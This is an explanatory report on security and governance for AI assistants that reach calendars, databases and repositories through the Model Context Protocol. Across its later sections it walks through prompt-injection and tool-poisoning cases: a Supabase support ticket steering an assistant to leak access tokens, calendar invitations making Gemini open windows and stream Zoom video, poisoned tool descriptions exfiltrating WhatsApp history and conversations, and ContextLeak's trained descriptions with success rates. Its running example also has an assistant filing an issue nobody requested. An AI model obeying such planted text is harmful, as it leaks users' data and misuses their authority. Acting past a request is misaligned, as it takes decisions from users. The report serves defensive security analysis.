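# AI assistants with live access to calendars, databases and code repositories: security and governance

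## How an AI assistant uses tools within one turn

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot are built on language models, which take in text and produce text. A language model alone can explain how to check a calendar but cannot check one. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes how the model suggests a list of steps and the user carries them out, opening the calendar, finding the document and creating the ticket. An assistant with live access does this work itself. Its developers give the model a list of tools, and the model uses one by writing a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out to read from or act on another system.

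The host is the application the user talks to. It runs the model and passes the model's tool calls to tool servers. A tool server is a program that provides tools to the host and communicates with the service behind them, such as a calendar or a database. Software accesses the user's account at that service with an access token, a digital credential that lets it act on the account without the password. Hosts and tool servers commonly communicate through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024.

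A turn is everything the assistant does between a user message and the final reply, including all tool calls. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, which describes the company's programming assistant, uses the word the same way. In that account, a turn can include many rounds of model output and tool calls, and it always ends with a message to the user. That message may be the least important product of the turn, because the assistant may already have rewritten files on the user's machine.

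### The loop, step by step

Before the model can call a tool, the host requests a list of available tools from each tool server. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description and a formal specification of the arguments it accepts. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, the host then combines the lists into one registry for the model, which includes both calendar and database tools.

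The host next assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives when it chooses its next step. At the start of a turn, the context holds the user's message, any earlier conversation and the tool descriptions. The model produces either a reply, which ends the turn, or a tool call. If it produces a tool call, the host sends the call to the right tool server, the server executes it and returns a result, and the host adds that result to the context. The model then runs on the longer context and chooses again.

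To use a tool such as a calendar, the model writes a few lines that name the tool and fill in its arguments. Conventional software performs every action that affects the outside world, and it can check, refuse or record each call, which helps anyone designing safeguards. But each new choice the model makes depends on the whole context, including whatever the last tool returned, which is a security concern.

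If a tool server rejects a date because it is in the past, the host should pass the error text to the model so that it can correct the date and retry, according to the current specification's tools page, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). Every result adds to the context, and hosts have to manage its length. OpenAI built methods for this into Codex, some of them after users reported bugs, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026).

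### Preparing for Thursday's meeting

Suppose a sales manager has connected an assistant to a calendar, a customer database and a code repository, the shared store where programmers keep a program's source text along with a list of known faults and planned work (each entry on that list is an "issue"). The manager types a request for help preparing for Thursday's customer meeting. The model's first tool call, in simplified MCP form, looks like this:

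```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_events",
    "arguments": { "date": "2026-12-03" }
  }
}
```

The calendar's tool server runs the lookup and returns:

```json
{
  "result": {
    "content": [{
      "type": "text",
      "text": "10:00 Quarterly review with Halden Foods"
    }],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Halden Foods is an invented customer. Its name is now in the context, and the model can use it in the next call. The three calls of the turn run as follows:

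| Tool server | Tool call | Result added to the context |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar | `list_events(date: "2026-12-03")` | 10:00, quarterly review with Halden Foods |
| Customer database | `find_customer(name: "Halden Foods")` | Customer C-1187; contract renews 31 January; complaint: spreadsheet export fails above 10,000 rows |
| Code repository | `create_issue(title: "Export fails above 10,000 rows (Halden Foods)")` | Issue 212 created |

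The model then runs a fourth time and replies with a short briefing on the customer and a note that the programmers now have an issue about the failed export.

The manager's request did not mention the customer's name, the database or the repository. The model got the name from the calendar and the complaint from the database. It filed an issue based on its own interpretation of "preparing". Many managers would be pleased, but some would have preferred to talk to the customer before anything went on record with the engineers.

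Information also moved between services that have no connection to each other. Under the design principles of Model Context Protocol, a tool server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The host keeps the full history and controls any interaction between servers. The example followed this principle, and the repository's tool server never queried the customer database. It still received a customer's name and complaint because the model copied both into the issue title. Separating the servers does little to stop the model from passing data between them once that data is in its context.

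Someone outside the company wrote the complaint in the customer record, so it could contain a prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an instruction its user did not give. The injection would be indirect, because it would arrive through content the model reads.

### The Model Context Protocol

Developers connected models to outside services before MCP existed, but they built each connection separately. With *n* AI applications and *m* services, that approach needs up to *n × m* connectors. If every application and service supports one shared protocol, the number falls towards *n + m*. Anthropic gave this reason for the protocol when it released it on 25 November 2024, writing in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* that every new data source required its own custom implementation. David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created the protocol at Anthropic. The release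 included ready-made tool servers for Google Drive, Slack, the code-hosting site GitHub and the database system Postgres, among others, so the combination in the Thursday example was close to possible from the first day.

Competitors adopted MCP within a year. By December 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Visual Studio Code and the programming tool Cursor all supported it, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. In that announcement, Anthropic donated the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. Anthropic founded the fund with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and its highest-tier members included Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Anthropic said the protocol's governance model would stay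 the same, and Soria Parra was still a lead maintainer when the project turned two, according to *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

The largest revision came on 28 July 2026, when the maintainers made the protocol stateless. Under the previous version, a host that used sessions first exchanged opening messages with a tool server and received a session identifier, which it attached to every later request. This tied the host to the machine that had issued the identifier, unless the operator's machines shared a session store. Each request now includes its protocol version and a statement of what the host supports, so any machine can answer it. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) compares the two versions. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the rest of the revision, including stricter authorization rules and the planned retirement of "sampling",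 a feature that lets a tool server request text from the host's model.

"Stateless" describes only the traffic between host and tool server. The turn's context still grows, and the revision adds to it. A tool server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, now returns an identifier for the basket, and the model writes that identifier into its later calls. The maintainers regard this as an improvement because the model can combine identifiers from different tools and work with them openly. The Japanese trade outlet @IT describes two drawbacks in *「MCPはもう特別な存在ではない」* (2026): the application has to manage state, and long exchanges that carry intermediate results make the context large. There is also a security risk, because if the model writes the wrong identifier for any reason, the call reaches the wrong record. Model Context Protocol therefore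 advises servers to treat an identifier only as a name and to check on every call whether the caller may use what it names.

A tool server can also pause in the middle of a call to ask the user a question, such as whether to delete three files. The server returns the question to the host, which collects the answer and sends the original call again with the answer attached. Since July 2026, a server may do this only while it is processing a request from the host, so every such question results from something the user or the assistant started.

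These rules will keep changing. The Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) announced in November that the maintainers have decided on two releases a year and aim to publish the next on 30 March 2027.

### What the adoption figures count

The most widely quoted measure of MCP's success is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the ready-made code programmers use to build hosts and tool servers. In December 2025 Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month for the Python and TypeScript SDKs. On the day of the July 2026 release, the Model Context Protocol Blog (2026) gave a figure close to half a billion a month across the project's main SDKs, while Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) stated that downloads had recently passed 400 million. The two figures are consistent if downloads kept rising after passing 400 million. *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million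 Monthly Downloads* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic's count was above 700 million by late November.

The SDK download curve is decent evidence that developers are busy with the protocol, but downloads don't count users or live connections, so the curve is a poor guide to how many calendars an assistant can read. A company's build system that reinstalls its packages every night adds about thirty downloads a month and no users, while a single installation may serve many people.

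Counts of tool servers have a similar weakness. In December 2025, Anthropic reported more than 10,000 "active" public servers, while the foundation's press release that month gave 10,000 "published" ones, a much weaker claim. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) collected 8,401 valid projects from six marketplaces and classed more than half as low-value or abandoned. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reported over 20,000 servers in one registry alone. The total therefore depends heavily on which sources one counts and which servers one excludes.

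Counts of tool calls are a closer measure of actual use. Calls by ChatGPT users through MCP reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, after more than doubling in a single month, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). Without the January number, however, this multiple doesn't show how many calls were made. Pinterest's staff make about 66,000 MCP tool calls a month, @IT reports, and the monitoring company Honeycomb told the Model Context Protocol Blog that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries. The closest figure for the number of people using these tools is Anthropic's statement that "millions" use the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory every day.

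Use is large and growing fast, but the published figures don't include how many accounts people have connected or what share of calls change something instead of only reading it. Those numbers would be more useful for security.

### Fixed sequences and chosen ones

Software has moved data between calendars, databases and code repositories for decades without language models. A programmer could automate the Thursday preparation with a short script that runs every Wednesday evening. It would read the next day's events, find the first one with an outside guest, look up the guest's company, and copy any open complaint into a new issue. The three services would receive much the same requests as in the example above.

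The script's author sets the sequence of calls in advance, so a colleague can read the code and list every call it could make before it runs. The text of a complaint fills a field in the issue and, barring a programming error, doesn't affect which call comes next. With the assistant, the model chooses the calls one at a time during the turn, based on a context that includes the complaint.

Choosing each call after reading the last result makes a model more flexible than a script. If the calendar entry reads only "Mette, quarterly", the script finds no company name and fails, whereas a model can search the database for a contact named Mette and carry on. The model can do this only because text it has just received can change its next step, which is also why a reviewer cannot predict its calls. Developers cannot make the calls as predictable as a script's without giving up some of this flexibility,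 for instance by fixing the order of calls in code and leaving the model only to write the briefing.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) documentation describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and invoke them automatically. The same page says that a human "should" always be able to deny a call, and that hosts "should" ask for confirmation of operations. In technical standards, "should" marks advice that an implementer may set aside for good reason, unlike "must", which marks an obligation. The protocol also requires no particular way of involving the user, so the company that built the host decides whether the sales manager sees the issue before the programmers do.

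Much of the protection around these services predates AI assistants, and some of it assumed that a person or fixed code chose each step. A company that issued an access token to a calendar program could examine what the program's code did with it. An administrator who found a new issue under a manager's name could assume the manager had decided to file it. A confirmation box made sense when the person clicking had just started the action and knew what it was. The Security Interest Group of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project has begun mapping where attacks can enter. Its list, on the project's site, ranges from the identity of servers and the control of callers through run-time behaviour to enforcement and audit. Each of these areas had established practices before models began choosing which calls to make.

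## Whose authority the assistant acts with

The issue about Halden Foods' failed export appears in the repository under the sales manager's name. The repository accepted the call because the manager has the right to file issues and the access token allowed the assistant to file one on the manager's behalf. These permissions don't establish whether preparing for a meeting required an issue, or whether the manager wanted one.

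It helps to separate what the user may do, what the token permits, what the task needs and what the user meant. The table does this for the Thursday turn, assuming the manager accepted broad default permissions when connecting each service.

| | Calendar | Customer database | Code repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the manager may do | Read and change own events, see colleagues' free times | Read and edit the sales team's customers | Read code and file issues in twelve repositories |
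| What the token permits | Read and change own events | Read and edit the sales team's customers | Read code and file issues in all twelve |
| What the task needs | Read Thursday's events | Read one customer's record | Nothing, on a strict reading |
| What the manager meant | Find the meeting | Learn what the customer cares about | Unclear |

The services can enforce the manager's rights and the token's scope because they keep records of both, but they have no record of the task. The only evidence of what the manager meant is one typed sentence, which reached the host and the model but not the repository.

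Security engineers usually apply a rule called least privilege, under which a program should hold only the authority its job requires. The Wednesday-evening script has one job, so its author can work out exactly what authority it needs. An assistant's job changes with every message. The manager connects the calendar once, and the token must cover whatever the manager might ask for in the following months, so it will grant more access than almost any single request needs.

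### How an OAuth grant works

OAuth is a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service without handing over the password. MCP adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025, as Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) recounts. If the calendar's provider runs its own tool server, the manager's grant goes like this:

1. The manager clicks "connect" in the host. The host sends the manager's browser to the provider's authorization server, the program that issues tokens, with a list of the scopes it wants.
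2. The authorization server asks the manager to log in and shows a consent screen that lists those scopes. The host never sees the password.
3. If the manager agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the host with a one-time code.
4. The host sends the code to the authorization server, with proof that it started the exchange. It receives an access token and often a refresh token, which it can later trade for new access tokens.
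5. The host attaches the access token to each tool call. The tool server checks that the token is genuine and current, and that its scopes cover the action.

If different companies run the tool server and the calendar, the tool server needs a second credential for the calendar, with its own scope.

A scope describes kinds of action on kinds of data, such as reading events or creating issues, not a whole task such as "prepare for Thursday". A host can begin with few scopes and request more when a tool server refuses a call for lack of permission, a procedure called step-up authorization. The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification clarifies how scopes accumulate in this procedure, according to WorkOS's *The biggest MCP spec update ships July 28* (2026). Step-up authorization limits what a new connection can do, but permissions tend to accumulate with use because users rarely have a reason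 to remove them.

Access tokens commonly expire within hours. The connection lasts much longer, since the host can use the refresh token to get a new access token without asking the manager again. Expiry limits the damage from a stolen access token but does little against a thief who also has the refresh token. To end the connection, the manager or the provider has to revoke the grant. Even after revocation, some services accept an access token until it expires, and revocation can't undo any copying of data that has already happened.

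Hosts and other intermediaries also store credentials that carry their customers' authority. For example, customers of Microsoft Security Copilot give it credentials for outside security products, and Microsoft keeps them on its servers, according to Okta's *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*.

### How many servers use OAuth

Trail of Bits points out that many services don't support OAuth, so users have to give the tool server an API key instead. An API key is a fixed string that identifies a program or account to a service, and it typically works until someone cancels it.

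*State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) estimates how many MCP servers require credentials and which kinds they use. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential management. Its researchers collected 5,205 repositories from GitHub and had a language model analyse each README, the file that explains how to install and use a program. About 88% of the servers required credentials. About 53% used static ones, either API keys or personal access tokens, which are long-lived tokens that a user creates by hand. Only 8.5% used OAuth, and the model could not classify the remaining 26.4%.

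The sample is large but has weaknesses. About 30% of the downloaded repositories did not contain a real tool server, so the percentages seem to rest on some 3,600 servers. Popular projects are overrepresented because GitHub's search returns at most 1,000 results per query and the researchers sorted by stars, which users award to projects they like. READMEs can also be out of date, and Skverer acknowledges that the model had trouble telling credential types apart.

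Even if every unclassified server used OAuth, OAuth's share would still be only about 35%. But the study counts projects, not connections, so a hobby project with one user counts as much as a server with a million. It also covers only open-source servers as they stood in October 2025. It is good evidence about the habits of programmers who publish tool servers, but it offers little evidence about the typical connection in ChatGPT or Claude.

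### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how a user of Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time, overwrote the company's billing records around 1977. The user did this by running a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. It also had permission to write files in a system directory, where it recorded statistics and where Tymshare kept the billing file. When the user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output, the operating system allowed the overwrite because the compiler had authority over that file, even though the user did not.

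Hardy traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used its own permission for the statistics and the user's permission for the user's files, but it could not specify which permission applied to a particular write. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize their holder to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the output there.

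The term "confused deputy" now covers any program that uses its legitimate authority at the prompting of someone who lacks that authority. The description fits an AI assistant well enough that Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends capabilities for agents too.

The comparison has limits. The Tymshare user ran the compiler personally and exploited permission that the company had given the compiler. With an assistant, the victim usually runs the program and lends it the authority at risk, while the attacker only supplies text that the assistant reads as it works. Hardy treats misuse of the authority of the person running a program as a companion problem, the Trojan horse.

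The compiler also ran fixed code. The attacker controlled only one input, the file name, and a programmer could have protected it with a capability. Any text in a model's context can affect its next call, so there is no single input to protect. If an assistant legitimately holds separate capabilities for the customer database and the repository, text in a complaint could still lead it to read from one and write to the other. Capabilities would usefully limit how much the assistant could misuse, but they would not stop the text from influencing how it uses them.

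In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk formally define what it means for a program to be free of confused deputy attacks and relate this to information-flow integrity, which roughly means that untrusted input cannot influence trusted actions. A conventional program can often be useful without violating this property, but an assistant doing its job violates it when it looks up "Mette" because her name appears in an outsider's calendar invitation.

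### The Supabase demonstration

In mid-2025 the security company General Analysis demonstrated a confused deputy using a database from Supabase, a database provider for app developers. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) quotes General Analysis's account. Supabase databases can use row-level security, rules that determine which rows of a table each role may read or change. A role is a database identity with its own permissions.

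The access-control company Pomerium lists three roles in the demonstration. A customer using the public support form could only create a ticket and add messages to it. A human support agent could read and answer tickets but could not access sensitive tables. The developer's assistant, Cursor, connected through Supabase's tool server with a role called `service_role`, which is exempt from row-level security and can run any query on any table.

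An attacker submitted a ticket containing instructions meant for an AI coding assistant. When a developer asked the assistant, Cursor, to list the latest tickets, the instructions entered the model's context. They were to copy a private table of access tokens into a new message on the ticket, where the attacker could read them. The assistant had permission for every step, so the database's access controls would not block it.

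Listing tickets required reading only one or two tables, but the assistant's role gave it access to the whole database. If Cursor had connected with the human support agent's role, the same text could still have misled the model, but the tokens would not have leaked.

In one of Supabase's two replies, posted on the discussion forum Hacker News in July 2025, an engineer wrote that the company had already begun to recommend read-only access and to wrap query results in text telling the model not to follow instructions inside them. He wrote that the published attacks stopped working after these changes, but that prompt injection in general remained unsolved. He also complained that General Analysis had not followed Supabase's disclosure process or responded to its messages.

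Supabase replied more fully in September 2025, in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*. It concedes that warnings to the model and experiments with classifiers, which try to recognize dangerous content, reduced the risk without eliminating it. It tells developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live data of real customers), but admits that many people who build apps with AI have no other copy of their database.

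Supabase objects that it had received no report of a customer losing data this way. This is a fair reminder that the attack was a demonstration, but it's weak evidence of safety, since a successful attack could look in the logs much like a developer's own queries. Supabase also denies that MCP bypasses row-level security, although it grants that the server in the demonstration ran with higher privilege. That objection is mostly about wording, since the database did enforce its rules, which exempt `service_role`.

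Supabase now advises developers to restrict the tool server to one project and turn on read-only mode, in which the server runs queries as a database user that cannot write. This is a much stronger safeguard than a warning in the model's context, because the database blocks writes whatever the model does. Willison notes that read-only mode would have removed the attacker's route for getting data out, which required the assistant to write to the ticket. The assistant could still read every table in the project, and another connected tool might carry the data elsewhere. Supabase still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in read-only mode.

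### Salesloft Drift: theft without deception

In August 2025, attackers stole data from hundreds of companies that used Drift, an AI chatbot from the sales-software company Salesloft. Businesses put Drift on their websites and connect it to services such as Salesforce, a customer database. The attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Drift held for its customers and used them to access these services directly, so they didn't need to deceive a model.

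The security firm Mandiant investigated and found that the attackers had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June, according to Salesloft's *Trust Center*. They downloaded code and added a guest user, then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they used the tokens to export customers' Salesforce data, according to Google's account of the campaign, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). They searched the exported records for passwords and cloud-service keys. Google told The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

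Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company and one of the victims, published a detailed timeline. The attackers first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August, and on 17 August they exported the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. It searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, though it had seen no suspicious use of them. Customers sometimes paste such credentials into support requests, so a token for one service exposed tokens for another.

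Cloudflare used Drift to let website visitors contact the company, but Drift's credential allowed its holder to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account and bulk-export the support cases. Cloudflare's recommendations include giving each integration the minimum access it needs and restricting the network addresses it may connect from. An address restriction might have stopped much of this theft, because genuine Drift traffic came from a known set of addresses and the attackers connected from others.

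Revocation worked, but it came two days after the last export that Google had dated. On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that Salesloft's notice that day asked customers to reconnect without mentioning that tokens had been stolen. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues added that the attackers had also used tokens for Drift's email integration to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft could invalidate the OAuth tokens centrally, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to cancel each key themselves at the service that issued it.

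Even a perfect defence against prompt injection would not have protected any Drift customer, because the attackers used stolen credentials. In the Supabase demonstration, no credential was stolen, so storing it more securely would have made no difference. Narrower permissions would have reduced the loss in both cases, so they deserve priority over measures that depend on predicting the type of attack.

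### The July 2026 authorization changes

A host may connect to dozens of tool servers that use different authorization servers, which makes a "mix-up" attack possible. A dishonest authorization server misleads the host about which server issued a one-time code, so the host sends it a code from an honest server. Under the July 2026 revision, an authorization server should identify itself as the issuer when it returns a code, and the host must check that identity before redeeming the code. The Model Context Protocol Blog describes the server's part only as a "should", so a server may omit its identity and leave the host with nothing to check.

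The revision also ties a host's own credentials to the authorization server that issued them. These credentials are the identifier and any secret that the host receives when it registers, and they are separate from the tokens it later obtains for users. A host may no longer present them to a different authorization server. If a tool server moves to a different authorization server, the host has to register again.

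Hosts must also state which tool server each requested token is for, so that a token for one server won't work at another. This addresses one version of the confused deputy problem, in which a dishonest tool server collects a token and replays it elsewhere. WorkOS, which sells authorization software, presents the requirement as a direct answer to the problem, but it would not have helped in the Supabase demonstration, where the right server received the right credential and the assistant misused it.

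Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension, moves the decision to grant access from the employee to the company's administrator. Ordinarily, each employee connects each tool server and sees a consent screen. Under the extension, the employee signs in to the company's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. The identity provider applies the administrator's rules and gives the host a signed statement about the employee, intended for one tool server. The host exchanges that statement for an access token at the tool server's authorization server.

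Managing authorization centrally lets an administrator control which hosts may reach which tool servers, instead of relying on hundreds of employees to read consent screens. But if the administrator mistakenly allows broad scopes, every employee's assistant gets them, including the assistants of people who would have declined. The access token also still covers a range of actions for a period of time, so the company has not specified what any particular turn needs.

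### State handles in the model's context

Kale (2026), who builds agent systems, argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that state handles, the identifiers that tool servers now give the model in place of sessions, create a new way to steal authority. Kale observes that a handle is just a string in the conversation, so a prompt injection could reveal it to an attacker or plant a different one.

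The attack works only if the server accepts the handle as proof of authority. Suppose an attacker obtains the handle for the sales manager's shopping basket and sends it with the attacker's own access token. A server that checks who owns the basket will refuse the request. Without that check, the attacker gets access to the basket, and the handle is a stolen credential. The check also protects against a planted handle. If an injection leads the manager's assistant to use the attacker's basket, the server will refuse because the manager's token doesn't match the basket's owner.

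Kale's title therefore blames the specification for what is mainly a mistake in particular servers, one the protocol's guidance already warns against. The July change does make the mistake more dangerous, because a handle sits in the context next to text from outsiders, whereas a session identifier used to travel in a part of the request that did not need to reach the model. The maintainers had a related problem. According to WorkOS, they removed the function that listed a server's running tasks because they could not restrict it safely without sessions.

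A carelessly written server treats a handle as both a name and a permission, much as Hardy treated a capability. But Hardy's compiler would have used capabilities without handling any textual file name. A model handles its references as text, so anyone who sees one can copy it.

If the manager owns two baskets, or two copies of a database, ownership checks do not stop an injection from leading the assistant to use the handle for the wrong one. The server will accept the call because the token and the handle both belong to the manager.

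## When text from a tool becomes an instruction

An injection that makes an assistant pick the wrong basket begins as ordinary data, such as a product review or a line in an email. This text can change the assistant's next tool call even though no software runs it as a program.

### One sequence of text

A language model receives its context as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software divides text. From that sequence it computes

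P(next token | token 1, token 2, …, token n)

which is a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. The developer's instructions, the user's request, the tool descriptions and the tool results are stretches of the same sequence, and any of them can shift the probabilities. Akamai's *Indirect Prompt Injection* traces the weakness to this joining of trusted instructions with outside text.

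Hosts use special tokens to mark where the user's message and each tool result begin, and developers train models to give the user's instructions more weight than anything in a tool result. But the model processes these markers as tokens, like the rest of the text, so they work only as well as the training does. Unlike an operating system, which can deny a program access to a file every time, a trained model ignores instructions in tool results most of the time, and how often depends on the wording, the task and the model.

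Kai Greshake and colleagues coined the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023), before most assistants had access to anyone's accounts. In one test, they planted a short instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article. When an application built on GPT-4 read the article, the instruction caused it to use its search tool to fetch a second instruction that the researchers had placed elsewhere.

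### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases had a similar problem. Many early websites built commands in the database language SQL by pasting a visitor's input into a line of text. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the input early and add a command of their own. In Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA*, Gilles Walbrou of the security company DataDome compares this attack to the one on AI assistants. The comparison naturally suggests trying the same fix for both.

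Parameterized queries prevent SQL injection. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the visitor's input, such as `SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?`. The program sends the input separately, and the database determines the command's structure before using it. The database then only compares the input with the names in the table, so the input cannot add a command, whatever characters it contains.

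A language model has no built-in step that separates instructions from data, so researchers have tried to train models to make the distinction. StruQ, short for "structured queries", trains a model on prompts that keep instructions and data in separate marked parts, so that it learns to act only on the instructions. This can lower the success rate of attacks, but because the separation is learned, nobody can list in advance all the cases where it will fail.

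A deeper obstacle is that an assistant has to understand text to do its job, such as summarizing a complaint, whereas a database can compare names without understanding them. If the sales manager asks the assistant to deal with this week's open tickets, the tickets should determine what it does. A refund request in a ticket is then a legitimate reason to look up an order, while a request for the customer list is an attack. Both come from an outsider and appear in the same field of the same record. Telling them apart requires judging what the manager wanted, which no parser can do.

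OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. SuperAlign reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has given a similar warning about fixing it inside the model, because current designs cannot reliably separate data from instructions. Neither statement rules out protection by software around the model.

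### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Tool results are the most exposed entry point for attackers, who often need only send the victim something. In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested this on Google's Gemini web application, Gemini mobile application and Google Assistant, all built on its Gemini models. They attacked only their own accounts. In most of the experiments, they sent an account a calendar invitation with a prompt injection in its title, then asked the assistant about upcoming events. The assistant called its calendar tool, and the title entered the context with the rest of the result.

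The attacker needed to know the victim's email address but nothing about the model's internals. The invitation also had to be added to the victim's calendar, which depends on a setting. Google lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they respond by email.

From this starting point, the researchers got the assistants to delete a calendar event, switch on a boiler and open the windows of an apartment. On Android phones, they started a Zoom call that streamed video of the user and opened a web page that revealed the phone's approximate location. The paper lists 14 scenarios, but three of them (phishing, disinformation and a self-spreading worm) rest on other demonstrations rather than new ones. The paper is strong evidence that these attacks were possible on consumer products in early 2025, but it gives no success rates.

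Google had built some separation into the system. Only a planning model could start the specialized agents for the calendar, the home and so on, and no agent could see another's context. But the user had asked what was on the calendar, so the calendar agent had to pass its output to the planning model. That output contained the injection, and the planning model could start the home agent. Some of the actions came only after the user's next, ordinary message, so a safeguard that checked only the turn in which the assistant read the calendar would have missed them.

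*Invitation Is All You Need* also rates the danger of each attack by scoring it from 0 to 3 on six factors, including the attacker's expertise and preparation time, and averaging the scores. Most attacks score 2.5, above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely". With the defences the authors recommend, the average falls to 7/6, or about 1.17, just below the 1.2 cutoff for "unlikely". The authors estimated how hard a defended assistant would be to attack, but did not test attacks on one. One more point on any factor would have moved the result into the next category, so the claimed reduction in risk deserves less weight than the attacks.

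Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google in February 2025. Google asked for 90 days and, before the paper came out, added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses, and classifiers that look for injections. It described the techniques as "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on Google's own products. Google validated the defences in internal tests, so outsiders have little to judge them by.

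*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) later broke the Zoom attack into the stages analysts use for conventional malware and found no reconnaissance stage. The attacker did not have to explore the victim's system first, because the assistant already had a list of its tools.

### Tool descriptions

A tool description reaches the model before any tool runs. The model reads the descriptions from all connected servers together, whoever wrote them. Unlike a complaint or a calendar title, a description is meant to direct the model. "Give dates as year, month, day" is an instruction, and a model that ignored it would make faulty calls. Developers therefore cannot simply train models to disregard instructions in descriptions.

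Invariant Labs, which builds security tools for agents, uses the term "tool poisoning" for hiding an injection in a tool's description. Its *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates this in Cursor. The researchers connected Cursor to a trustworthy WhatsApp tool server and to a second server, which they controlled, with a tool that returned a fact of the day. The fact tool's description contained instructions about how to use WhatsApp's sending tool. The next message the model sent went to the researchers' number and included the user's message history.

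The model never called the fact tool. Isolating the malicious server's code would not have stopped the attack, which needed only the tool's description. MCP's principle that one server should not see into another also held. The WhatsApp server received a correctly formed call from a host with legitimate access, and WhatsApp's encryption protected the stolen history on its way to the attacker. The malicious server showed a harmless description until the user had approved it, and Cursor's confirmation box displayed only the harmless beginning of the outgoing message.

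In a second experiment, Invariant Labs attacked without a malicious server. The researchers sent the user a WhatsApp message containing an injection, which entered the context when the assistant listed recent chats. The attack leaked the user's contacts, but it was somewhat harder to achieve, and the researchers had to fit the text to the data format around it, much as early SQL injection attackers did. They suggest that training gives tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results stand out less in the context. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers tested only one host and gave no success rate, so the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

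Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) describes another poisoned tool description from the same month. It had no effect until a chosen phrase came up in conversation, then led the model to forward everything said so far. An attacker could choose a phrase that suggests valuable data, such as the name of an internal project, to take less data and attract less attention.

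This weakness appears wherever a model has tools and reads text from outsiders. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) points out that it does not come from MCP itself. By contrast, the developers of one WhatsApp tool server fixed an ordinary software flaw with an update. Before version 0.2.1, the server accepted commands on the user's computer without checking who sent them, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* (2026). No update to a WhatsApp server could have stopped a different server's description from influencing the model.

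### ContextLeak

A tool server normally sees only the arguments the model writes into a call. In *ContextLeak*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied whether a tool's name and description could get an agent to put the rest of its context into those arguments. They trained a language model by trial and error to write such descriptions, rewarding it when a test agent selected the malicious tool and giving it a larger reward when the agent copied more of its context into the call. The resulting descriptions present the tool as a normal part of the work and the context as information the tool needs, without any explicit command.

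The attacker in this study knows which agent product the victim uses, but not which model runs it, what the victim asks or which other tools are present. The success rates apply only once the victim has installed the malicious tool. Each trial is one request from one simulated user, and the main measure is how often the agent selects the malicious tool.

In the test aimed at the user's prompt, agents running Qwen-3-8B, the model used to train the attack, selected the tool in 92% of trials. The attack also worked on models that were not used to train it, with selection rates of 81% for GPT-5-mini, 71% for GPT-5.1 and 60% for GPT-4.1. Once an agent selected the tool, it usually copied the prompt almost word for word.

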